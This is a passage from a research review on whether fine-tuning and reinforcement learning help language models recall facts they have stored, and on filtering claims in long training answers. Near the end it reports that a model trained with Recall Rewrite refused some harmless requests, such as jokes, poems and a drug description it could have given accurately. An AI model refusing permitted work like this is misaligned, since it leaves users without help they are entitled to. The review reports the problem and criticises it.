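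Smaller models, like those in most fine-tuning experiments, encode far fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded was 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model and 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts stored in three models with 7–9 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They counted a fact as perfectly known to a model if the probe scored every right answer above every wrong one.

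For example, Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries, although it sometimes produced "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to each of these lists by hand, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. A probe that ranked answers at random would seldom do so well, unless the model had produced only a few different answers.

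This is good evidence that a model can hold information about an answer it almost never gives. But recognising the right answer on a list is easier than producing it, so the result doesn't show that training could get the model to produce all these facts.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested whether 16 models could recall facts they seldom produce when given the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers with at least two tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

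The first token of an answer can also help a model guess the rest, just as someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" may guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers compared the right first token with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and was about equally probable. Four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge of these answers, but guessing probably explains part of the improvement.

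### How rewards are turned into training

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether RL can make such facts easier to produce. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to answer with a single short phrase and no reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

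The researchers used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model is asked eight times where Marta Ilves was born, and answers Tartu, which is correct, once and Tallinn seven times. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the Tartu answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each Tallinn answer gets about −0.38.

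| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers to a question are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model at that step. If only one answer is right, it gets a large advantage. In the groups of five that Yang and colleagues used, a single right answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5.

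They trained on 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA (trivia), 5,000 from PopQA, and 2,000 from SimpleQA, which is deliberately difficult. To make sure the test measured recall of other facts, they searched for test questions similar to the training questions and removed those that asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. They kept questions that shared only an answer with a training question, so a model could still have benefited from learning which answers are common.

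### RL and supervised fine-tuning on the same questions

The researchers compared RL with three other ways to train on the same data:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses the reference answers.
- Rejection fine-tuning samples five answers to each question, keeps one right answer if there is one, and fine-tunes the model on it. The researchers repeated this for up to 15 rounds, sampling new answers each time.
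- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer. The pairs stay the same throughout training.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The last three columns are averages over the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Natural Questions, Llama | Natural Questions, OLMo | Natural Questions, Qwen | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
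|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 55.9 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 57.3 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| RL | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 | 65.2 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL had by far the largest effect on Natural Questions, raising accuracy by 13–16 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 2–3 points in two models and slightly lowered it in Llama. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter version before RL, which scored 34.6%. RL raised the larger model's score to 49.6%.

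RL's advantage was much smaller on PopQA, where supervised fine-tuning gained 5.3 points and RL gained 6.5. For Qwen, the two methods were almost equal (22.1% and 22.3%). PopQA has only 16 relations and its questions follow fixed templates, so perhaps there is less to learn about how to answer them. Since supervised fine-tuning did improve accuracy on PopQA, the paper's statement that it doesn't generalise to held-out questions is too strong.

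Grading may inflate the gains from RL, because the same model assigned the training rewards and graded the test. The researchers had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the trained models hadn't learned to get wrong answers past it. But it rejected 11 right answers from before RL and only 5 from after. Right answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the grader's count, but from 56 to 64 by the human count.

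In this sample, 6 of the 14 extra points came from answers that had become easier to grade. The sample is too small to estimate the size of this effect reliably, but some of the improvement in the table probably comes from changes in wording.

The grader's flexibility also mattered during training. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, RL improved accuracy on Natural Questions by just 1–4 points. They think this is because exact matching rejects many right answers and leaves too few rewards to learn from.

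RL must also have changed which answers the models were most likely to give. If it had only made their most likely answers even more likely, sampling 32 answers from the original model and choosing the most common one should have worked about as well, but this majority vote brought only marginal gains.

### Which answers RL brings out

To see which errors RL corrected, the researchers drew 128 samples for each fact before RL and counted the right answers as a measure of the fact's accessibility. They then looked at held-out test questions that the original model had got wrong under greedy decoding.

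On Natural Questions, RL corrected about 84% of these errors when at least 65 of the 128 samples had been right, about 52% when 9–16 had been right, and 6–13% when none had. After supervised fine-tuning, the PaLM 2 model never correctly answered more than 3.2% of the test questions in SliCK's Unknown category. The two experiments used different questions, models and grading, but the comparison suggests that a better training method could get models to produce some facts they appear not to know.

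The researchers also counted how many test questions a model answered correctly at least once in a given number of tries. After RL, the model did about as well with one or two tries as it had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 tries, the original model did nearly as well as the RL-trained one. They conclude that RL mostly makes correct answers that had low probabilities more likely, rather than adding facts.

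Removing overlapping questions supports that conclusion better than the 256 tries do. A model can get a right answer by luck in 256 tries, especially when few answers are plausible, but training on other people's birthplaces could not have taught it where Ilves was born.

### The facts that taught the model most

Yang and colleagues next divided the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by accessibility and trained a separate model on each group, with the same number of questions in each. They measured how much of the full improvement each group recovered:

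share recovered = (accuracy after training on the group − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on all the data − original accuracy)

| Training questions | Right answers out of 128 before RL | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible | 0 | 83% |
| Partly accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65–128 | 31% |
| Inaccessible and partly accessible together | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

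The researchers left out questions that a model answered correctly only once or twice, because so few right answers are hard to tell from chance. The figures are averages over two datasets and three models.

The inaccessible questions make up only about 18% of the full training data but, according to the abstract, "drive" about 83% of the gain. The percentages for the three separate groups add up to 184%, so they are not shares of a single total. A model could evidently have learned most of what it learned from one group by training on another. The researchers matched the sizes of the combined groups separately from those of the single groups, so the combination's perfect score may be partly due to having more data.

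As in supervised fine-tuning, partly known facts did better than the best-known ones. However, the facts a model never gets right came first in reinforcement learning, although they had come last in supervised fine-tuning.

### Why facts that look unknown can help

The most likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answer even if the model has stored nothing that supports it, while RL reinforces only answers the model has produced itself. If the model never produces the right answer to a question, RL on that question barely changes it.

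A simplified calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how different the two methods are. Suppose each possible answer is one token with its own score, and let p be the model's probability for the right one. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. A step of GRPO raises it, on average, in proportion to the expected value of √(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of right answers in the group. With groups of five, this gives:

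| Probability of the right answer | Push from supervised fine-tuning | Average push from RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two columns have different scales because the methods use different learning rates, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Supervised fine-tuning makes its largest updates on the answers a model is least likely to give, while RL makes almost none on them. These answers include facts the model has never stored, and Kaplan and colleagues found that learning such facts disturbs what a model knows about similar subjects.

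The calculation therefore explains why unknown facts do little harm in RL, but not why they would help most. It predicts that partly accessible facts have the strongest effect at the start of training.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on what happens later in training. When they trained on inaccessible questions alone, the average reward began near zero and rose steadily. The model occasionally gave a right answer, and training made it give that answer more often. If the model starts with a 1% chance of answering correctly, that chance can rise through the whole range in which RL has the most effect, whereas a fact that starts at 90% has little room to improve.

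A few successes could be enough to start this process. With at most about 1,800 inaccessible questions, five answers per question and eight passes through the data, the model gives up to 72,000 answers. If one in a thousand is right, the model gives about 70 right answers before any of them become more probable.

This accounts well for the poor result with highly accessible facts, but it is less clear why the inaccessible facts also beat the partly accessible ones, which start closer to the range where RL works best. One possible explanation draws on the one-layer theory of Ghosal and colleagues. If a model gives 128 wrong answers, its generic guess for that type of question is probably wrong too, so it can succeed only by using what it has stored about the subject. Rewarding those successes might strengthen attention to the subject in other questions. Nobody has tested this in an RL experiment.

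The inaccessible group may also contain facts that the model knew but worded in a way the grader rejected. RL would then teach the model to use wording the grader accepts, which would help on other questions. RL can also reinforce guessing, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a recalled fact.

The contrast between the two methods also rests on separate experiments. Yang and colleagues trained the three accessibility groups only with RL, so there is no direct comparison of how useful the same facts are to the same model under RL and supervised fine-tuning. Their models had already learned to follow instructions, while the PaLM 2 model and the Llama models in the mastery experiments were base models. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three groups would be a simple and valuable test.

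### Training on rare facts to recall common ones

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong in all three attempts and grouped them by how often the subject and answer appear near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text.

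The 731 training questions were about pairs that never appeared together, and the 208 test questions were about pairs that appeared together more than 100 times. The two sets also covered different relations. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while nearly half the test questions asked about composers and the rest about things like parents and capitals.

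The researchers then trained the model on the rare facts in six ways. The last column shows the number of right answers, calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Training method | Source of the training answers | Test accuracy | Right answers out of 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers | 0.96% | 2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, one round | The original model | 2.40% | 5 |
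| Rejection fine-tuning, repeated | The current model, for every batch | 9.62% | 20 |
| GRPO, fixed answers | The original model | 3.37% | 7 |
| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | The latest model, once per epoch | 7.69% | 16 |
| GRPO, always fresh | The current model, before every update | 10.1% | 21 |

RL on facts the model had probably never seen let it recall some common facts it had failed to produce before, while supervised fine-tuning on the same questions had almost no effect. In a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the figures were 7.05% for RL and 0.64% for supervised fine-tuning.

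This supports the idea that a model benefits from training on its own answers, but the large improvement came when the model kept producing new answers as it learned. Training on correct answers sampled once from the original model was barely better than training on reference answers.

The effect is small in absolute terms, since even the best method left about 90% of the test questions without a correct answer. The original score of 0% is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had failed three times, and it would have answered some of them correctly on a fourth try. Selection can't explain the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning, because both were tested on the same questions.

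It is unclear what RL rewarded. If the model had stored none of the training facts, it could earn rewards only by guessing. Genres, which account for 161 of the 731 questions, are fairly easy to guess from a title. Dolma is also only a stand-in for Qwen's training data, so the model may have seen some of the facts elsewhere. The reward also counted any response that contained an accepted answer as right, which could encourage a model to name several candidates.

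The two studies' findings differ on whether a model also needs to learn from its wrong answers. Repeated rejection fine-tuning uses only right answers, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it scored within one question of GRPO. It was far behind in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and they concluded that wrong answers provide an essential part of the training signal.

The choice of training questions may explain this. Yang and colleagues used both easy and hard questions. Rejection fine-tuning keeps one right answer for every question the model can answer, which means much of its training is on facts the model already knows well. GRPO gets no training signal from a question once all the answers in a group are right. Zhang and colleagues started with only questions the model had failed, so there were no easy questions for GRPO to leave out. Zhang and colleagues also sampled new answers for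 every batch, while Yang and colleagues did so once per round.

### The failure on SimpleQA

Neither RL nor any of the other methods helped on SimpleQA. After RL training on SimpleQA, test accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7% for Llama and from 4.2% to 3.9% for Qwen, but rose from 3.6% to 4.3% for OLMo. Models trained with RL on the other datasets improved on one another's test questions but gained little on SimpleQA.

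Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of rewards and advise using RL only on datasets where the model already has some success, but scarce rewards can't be the whole explanation. The inaccessible questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions began with an even lower success rate than SimpleQA, and training on them worked very well.

A better explanation may be that these models have stored few of the facts in SimpleQA. Training on it would then have little to reinforce, and even a model that had learned better recall from other data would have few of these facts to recall. A model may fail a question in all 128 tries whether or not it has stored the answer. To separate these cases, researchers could use the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues before training, then run RL separately on facts the model has encoded and facts it hasn't.

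### RL with reasoning

Models can also recall more facts when they write out some reasoning before they answer, even for questions that need no chain of logic, such as where someone was born. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

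Reasoning also has a risk. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model invents facts in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used RL to improve this kind of reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on TriviaQA and rewarded it only for the final answer, with a small penalty for the wrong format. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on reasoning that the original model had written when it answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the single answer extracted by another model contained the reference answer.

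| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

As in the experiments with short answers, RL did better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own successes. The benefit carried over to other datasets but was much smaller there, and the rise on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

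The size of the gain again depends heavily on how the researchers scored answers. When they required an exact match, accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points instead of 9.9. Most of the larger gain must come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

The model's reasoning did not obviously improve. Its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the answers that RL corrected, the model reached the right answer sooner. RL may therefore have improved direct recall here too, even though the model could reason before answering. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would show how much of the improvement remains.

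## Training on long answers built from what the model knows

In most of the experiments so far, each training answer was a single short fact. Developers usually train assistants on longer answers, which can mix facts the base model knows well with others it knows only partly or not at all.

Such mixtures are common in ordinary training data. *Stick to What You Know* analysed 3,467 answers from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. The answers contained 18.5 claims on average. About 38% of the claims required no stored facts, for example because they were opinions. Of the rest, the small base model Qwen3-4B knew 79%, according to a test described below. About two-thirds of the answers contained at least one claim that the model didn't know, so discarding them would remove most of the training data.

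### Counting and checking claims

Researchers usually score long answers with FActScore. A language model splits each answer into claims that can be checked one at a time, a search finds relevant passages in Wikipedia or on the web, and a second model checks whether the passages support each claim. The score is the percentage of supported claims in each answer, averaged over all answers.

The original FActScore lowers the score of an answer with fewer than ten claims, while the version in *Stick to What You Know* counts a refusal as fully supported. Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each, with eight supported claims in one and two in the other, and refuses to write a third. Its score under the second version is 67%, although only half of its claims are supported. If it also refuses to write the worse biography, its score rises to 93%, but the number of supported claims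 falls from ten to eight. The score therefore needs to be read together with the numbers of supported claims and refusals.

*From Parameters to Prompts* directly compares long and short answers. The researchers sampled two short passages about each of 2,000 people from a base model, then divided the people into halves by the passages' accuracy. At early stopping, Llama-3.1-8B had a FActScore of 58.3% after fine-tuning on biographies of people in the half with more accurate passages, and 55.5% with the other half. Across two models and two stopping points, the gap was 2–3 points, compared with 12–16 points for short answers from EntityQuestions.

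The effect is in the same direction but much smaller, possibly because each half contained both known and unknown claims. The length of training mattered more here. By convergence, the Llama model trained on the better-known half had lost 8.6 points.

### Deciding which claims a model knows

To separate the claims within an answer, the researchers in *Stick to What You Know* developed a method called Recall Rewrite:

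1. GPT-5-mini splits a training answer into claims and marks those that depend on stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each marked claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5-mini compares the ten answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if it judges that too little information remains.

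One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer left out the figure. The method removes true claims like this one because the model can't recall them.

It also makes mistakes. For example, the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 was removed because three of the model's ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. The model never contradicted 19% of the removed claims. The "unknown" claims therefore include some that the model partly knows. The "known" claims do too, because supporting answers to two of the five questions can be enough for a claim to count as known.

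In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs less computation, based on the probability the model assigns to a claim in its context. They removed the quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty.

### Training a model on its own answers

An earlier approach has the base model write the training answers, which avoids the need to sort claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write biographies from memory and again with retrieved documents. The documents raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. But the model scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written from memory.

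Both fine-tuned models made about 13.5 correct claims per biography, but the one trained on the more accurate text made 23.7 errors, compared with 21.8 for the other. It seems to have learned to give more details without knowing them. The difference is small and comes from only 183 test biographies. The difference was much larger with preference training (DPO). The score was 23.5% when the model learned to prefer text based on documents to its own, and 41.6% when it learned to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies.

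Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on Open Assistant, replacing the human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. FActScore on biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. Correct claims fell slightly, from 21.1 to 19.9 per biography, while errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5.

A model's own answers also contain errors, which may matter more for smaller models. When *Stick to What You Know* applied FLAME to Qwen3-4B, the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 36% to 34%.

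### Changing only the share of known claims

*Stick to What You Know* ran its best-controlled test with three versions of the same training set. Each version had the same 2,079 prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but a different share of known claims among those that depend on stored knowledge. The paper tested Qwen3-4B on 500 prompts from WildHalu, which covers people, places, products and other subjects, and on 500 requests for biographies. The table gives totals over all the answers. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the paper's results.

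| Test | Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | 100% | 97 | 5,418 | About 980 | 84.7% |
| WildHalu | 50% | 45 | 5,806 | About 1,570 | 78.7% |
| WildHalu | 0% | 22 | 4,458 | About 1,190 | 79.0% |
| Biographies | 100% | 214 | 2,679 | About 2,490 | 51.8% |
| Biographies | 50% | 13 | 4,268 | About 6,540 | 39.5% |
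| Biographies | 0% | 4 | 3,680 | About 5,730 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims in the training answers from 50% to 100% made the model's answers more accurate, but they contained less correct information. In the biographies, the model made about 1,590 fewer supported claims and about 4,040 fewer unsupported ones, or roughly 2.5 fewer unsupported claims for each supported claim lost. On WildHalu, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1.

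The model trained only on known claims gave less correct information because it refused to write some biographies. When it did write one, it made 9.4 supported claims on average, compared with 8.8 for the 50% model. This comparison favours the first model, because the people it refused to write about were probably harder to write about accurately.

FActScore overstates the improvement on biographies because refusals earn credit. The score rose from 38.7% to 69.9%, but without that credit it rose from about 37% to 47%.

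Surprisingly, going from 50% to 0% known claims had almost no effect on the share of supported claims. If each unknown claim did a similar amount of harm, accuracy should have kept falling. The refusals in the training set may explain why it didn't. They mostly replaced answers with more unknown claims than usual, so when the remaining answers contain only known claims, the model can learn when to answer and when to refuse. Unknown claims in the answers make that distinction less clear, and the model then hardly ever refuses.

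With the full training set, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. When the researchers kept the same rewritten answers but cut the number of refusals from 302 to 100, the share rose only to 43.9%, so more than half of the improvement depended on the extra refusals.

Most refusals in the biography test were sensible. For 224 of the 248 people whom only the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about, fewer than 40% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's claims were correct. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about the drug were correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, many of them requests for jokes or poems. The training set included a refusal to tell a funny joke, although telling one requires no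 factual knowledge.

### Accuracy without so many refusals

The next table compares Qwen3-4B models trained on different versions of the Open Assistant answers.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 8,059 | 76.6% | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 5,066 | 34.0% |
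| Uncertain claims removed (Wu and colleagues) | 8,111 | 81.2% | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest accuracy, but removing the claims the model was least certain about may be better for a general assistant. It raised accuracy by 5–9 points with almost no change in the number of supported claims, and the resulting model refused only three of the 1,000 prompts.

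Wu and colleagues did find a drawback when they removed uncertain claims from another set of long answers and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The model became more accurate, but GPT-4o rated its answers less helpful. Because GPT-4o had been told to ignore whether the answers were true, it could have counted false details as helpful. Part of the measured drop in helpfulness may therefore reflect fewer false details.

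### Partly known claims in long answers

None of these studies trained a model on partly known claims alone, so they don't test whether such claims make the best training data for long answers. The closest evidence comes from stricter versions of the Recall Rewrite filter, each used with 100 refusals in the training data.

| Requirement for keeping a claim | Claims kept | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
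|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 6,006 | 82.8% | 2,989 | 43.9% |
| Standard, with no contradicting answers | 62.3% | 5,312 | 84.3% | 2,802 | 49.3% |
| Three questions with two supporting answers each, and no more than two with a contradicting answer | 53.6% | 5,206 | 82.3% | 3,198 | 49.8% |

The filter that allows no contradictions removes claims that are partly known in the ordinary sense, meaning that the model sometimes got them right and sometimes contradicted them. Removing them made the answers more accurate on both tests. In the biographies, refusals fell from 66 to 40, so more refusals can't explain the rise in accuracy.

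This is weak evidence that partly known claims are less useful in long answers than in short ones. The stricter filter also shortened the training answers, from 16.5 claims to 14.9, and the researchers didn't replace the removed claims with better-known ones. The total number of supported claims fell on both tests. With the third filter, accuracy rose on biographies but fell slightly on WildHalu.

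A short question asks for one particular fact, so a model can score better only by recalling it more often. Results may differ for long answers because the model can also score better by leaving out facts it is unlikely to get right. Training on partly known claims might improve its recall but also encourage it to state more claims that it often gets wrong. Researchers could test this by training one model on well-known claims and another on the same number of partly known ones, then giving both models short questions and requests for long answers.

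### Filtering by the model's internal beliefs

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning on claims that outside documents support with fine-tuning on claims that the model appears to represent as true. The researchers identified the second kind with a probe trained on the model's internal activations, and they call the probe's predictions the model's beliefs. They trained the probe on claims that had been checked against documents and that were about people who were not in the fine-tuning or test sets.

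The researchers fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B. The training text came from either Wikipedia or the model itself. Shorter answers can be more accurate because they are short, so they kept the number of claims in each training example the same across methods. The table gives the percentage of supported claims in biographies of other people.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2 |
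|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia, filtered by beliefs | 66.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, filtered by documents | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text, filtered by beliefs | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

(For Llama-2, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

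The researchers repeated the experiment with plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. With the model's own text, filtering by beliefs did better than filtering by documents in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 points.

This method trains the model on some false claims, and fine-tuning could reinforce those errors. Documents supported only 64–86% of the claims that the belief filter kept. Some of the others were probably true, since a Wikipedia page can leave out a fact and the automatic checker agreed with human labels only 83% of the time, but some must have been false. The test wouldn't reveal this damage, because its questions are about people who weren't in the training data.

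The belief filter also favours vague claims, which are easier to get right. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the belief filter kept the claim that he published books, while only the document filter kept the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. On short trivia questions, which leave little room for vagueness, the belief filter did slightly worse than the document filter, with 71.0% against 72.9% for Mistral and 64.8% against 65.8% for Llama-2.

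All the methods greatly reduced the amount of information in the answers. With the belief filter, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model declined to write 29% of them. Judging by the paper's averages, a typical biography went from about 19 supported claims to 8, and from about 44 unsupported claims to 2 or 3. Some of the new biographies contained almost no information, such as "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

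Training on one subject also improved accuracy on others. After Mistral trained on belief-filtered plot summaries, 68.6% of the claims in its biographies were supported, up from 29.6%, although it refused 45% of the biography requests. Plot summaries contain little information about real people's lives, so this training must mainly have changed which claims the model states and which it leaves out. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning made more stored facts available.

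### Choosing training data and paying for the measurements

Developers can also select whole examples instead of editing claims. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, sampled several answers to each training prompt and estimated the model's familiarity with the example from how consistent the answers were and how many had the same meaning as the training answer. Selecting by familiarity alone reduced errors but made the model worse at following instructions, so they used quality ratings as well.

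Training on the best 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples raised FActScore on biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%. But three methods that selected 5% of the examples for quality alone reached 47.9–48.2%, so most of the gain didn't require measuring what the model knew.

The compute needed to measure knowledge depends on how many answers the base model must produce. The PaLM 2 study used 170 answers per fact. At that rate, testing the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims in the Open Assistant answers would take about 6.8 million answers. Recall Rewrite needs ten per claim, or about 400,000. GPT-5-mini's part of the work cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per training example. A million similar examples would cost about $12,700, plus the cost of running the base model. Developers would also have to repeat the measurements for each new base model.

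For short factual answers, sorting the data often isn't worth the effort. Training on an unsorted mixture worked about as well as training on partly known facts when training stopped early, and training on a random sample worked only slightly worse than training on questions about popular subjects. For long answers, removing the claims the model is least certain about is a reasonable first step, since it requires no sampled answers and hardly reduced the number of supported claims in the Qwen3-4B comparison.

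Training only on claims the model already knows, and on refusals where too few of those claims remain, makes more sense when a false statement does more harm than a missing one. Developers who do this should leave jokes, poems and other prompts that don't depend on facts unchanged, and measure the number of correct claims as well as their share. Replacing human answers with better-researched ones is risky if the base model doesn't know the added details.

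Reinforcement learning may help a model state more of the correct facts that it has stored but seldom produces. Facts that it hasn't stored have to come from further training or from search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose developers try to improve the coverage of facts in pretraining and use search for rare or recent ones. They found that more than 60% of the pages relevant to their factual tests were missing from the final pretraining data, partly because their own filters had removed them.
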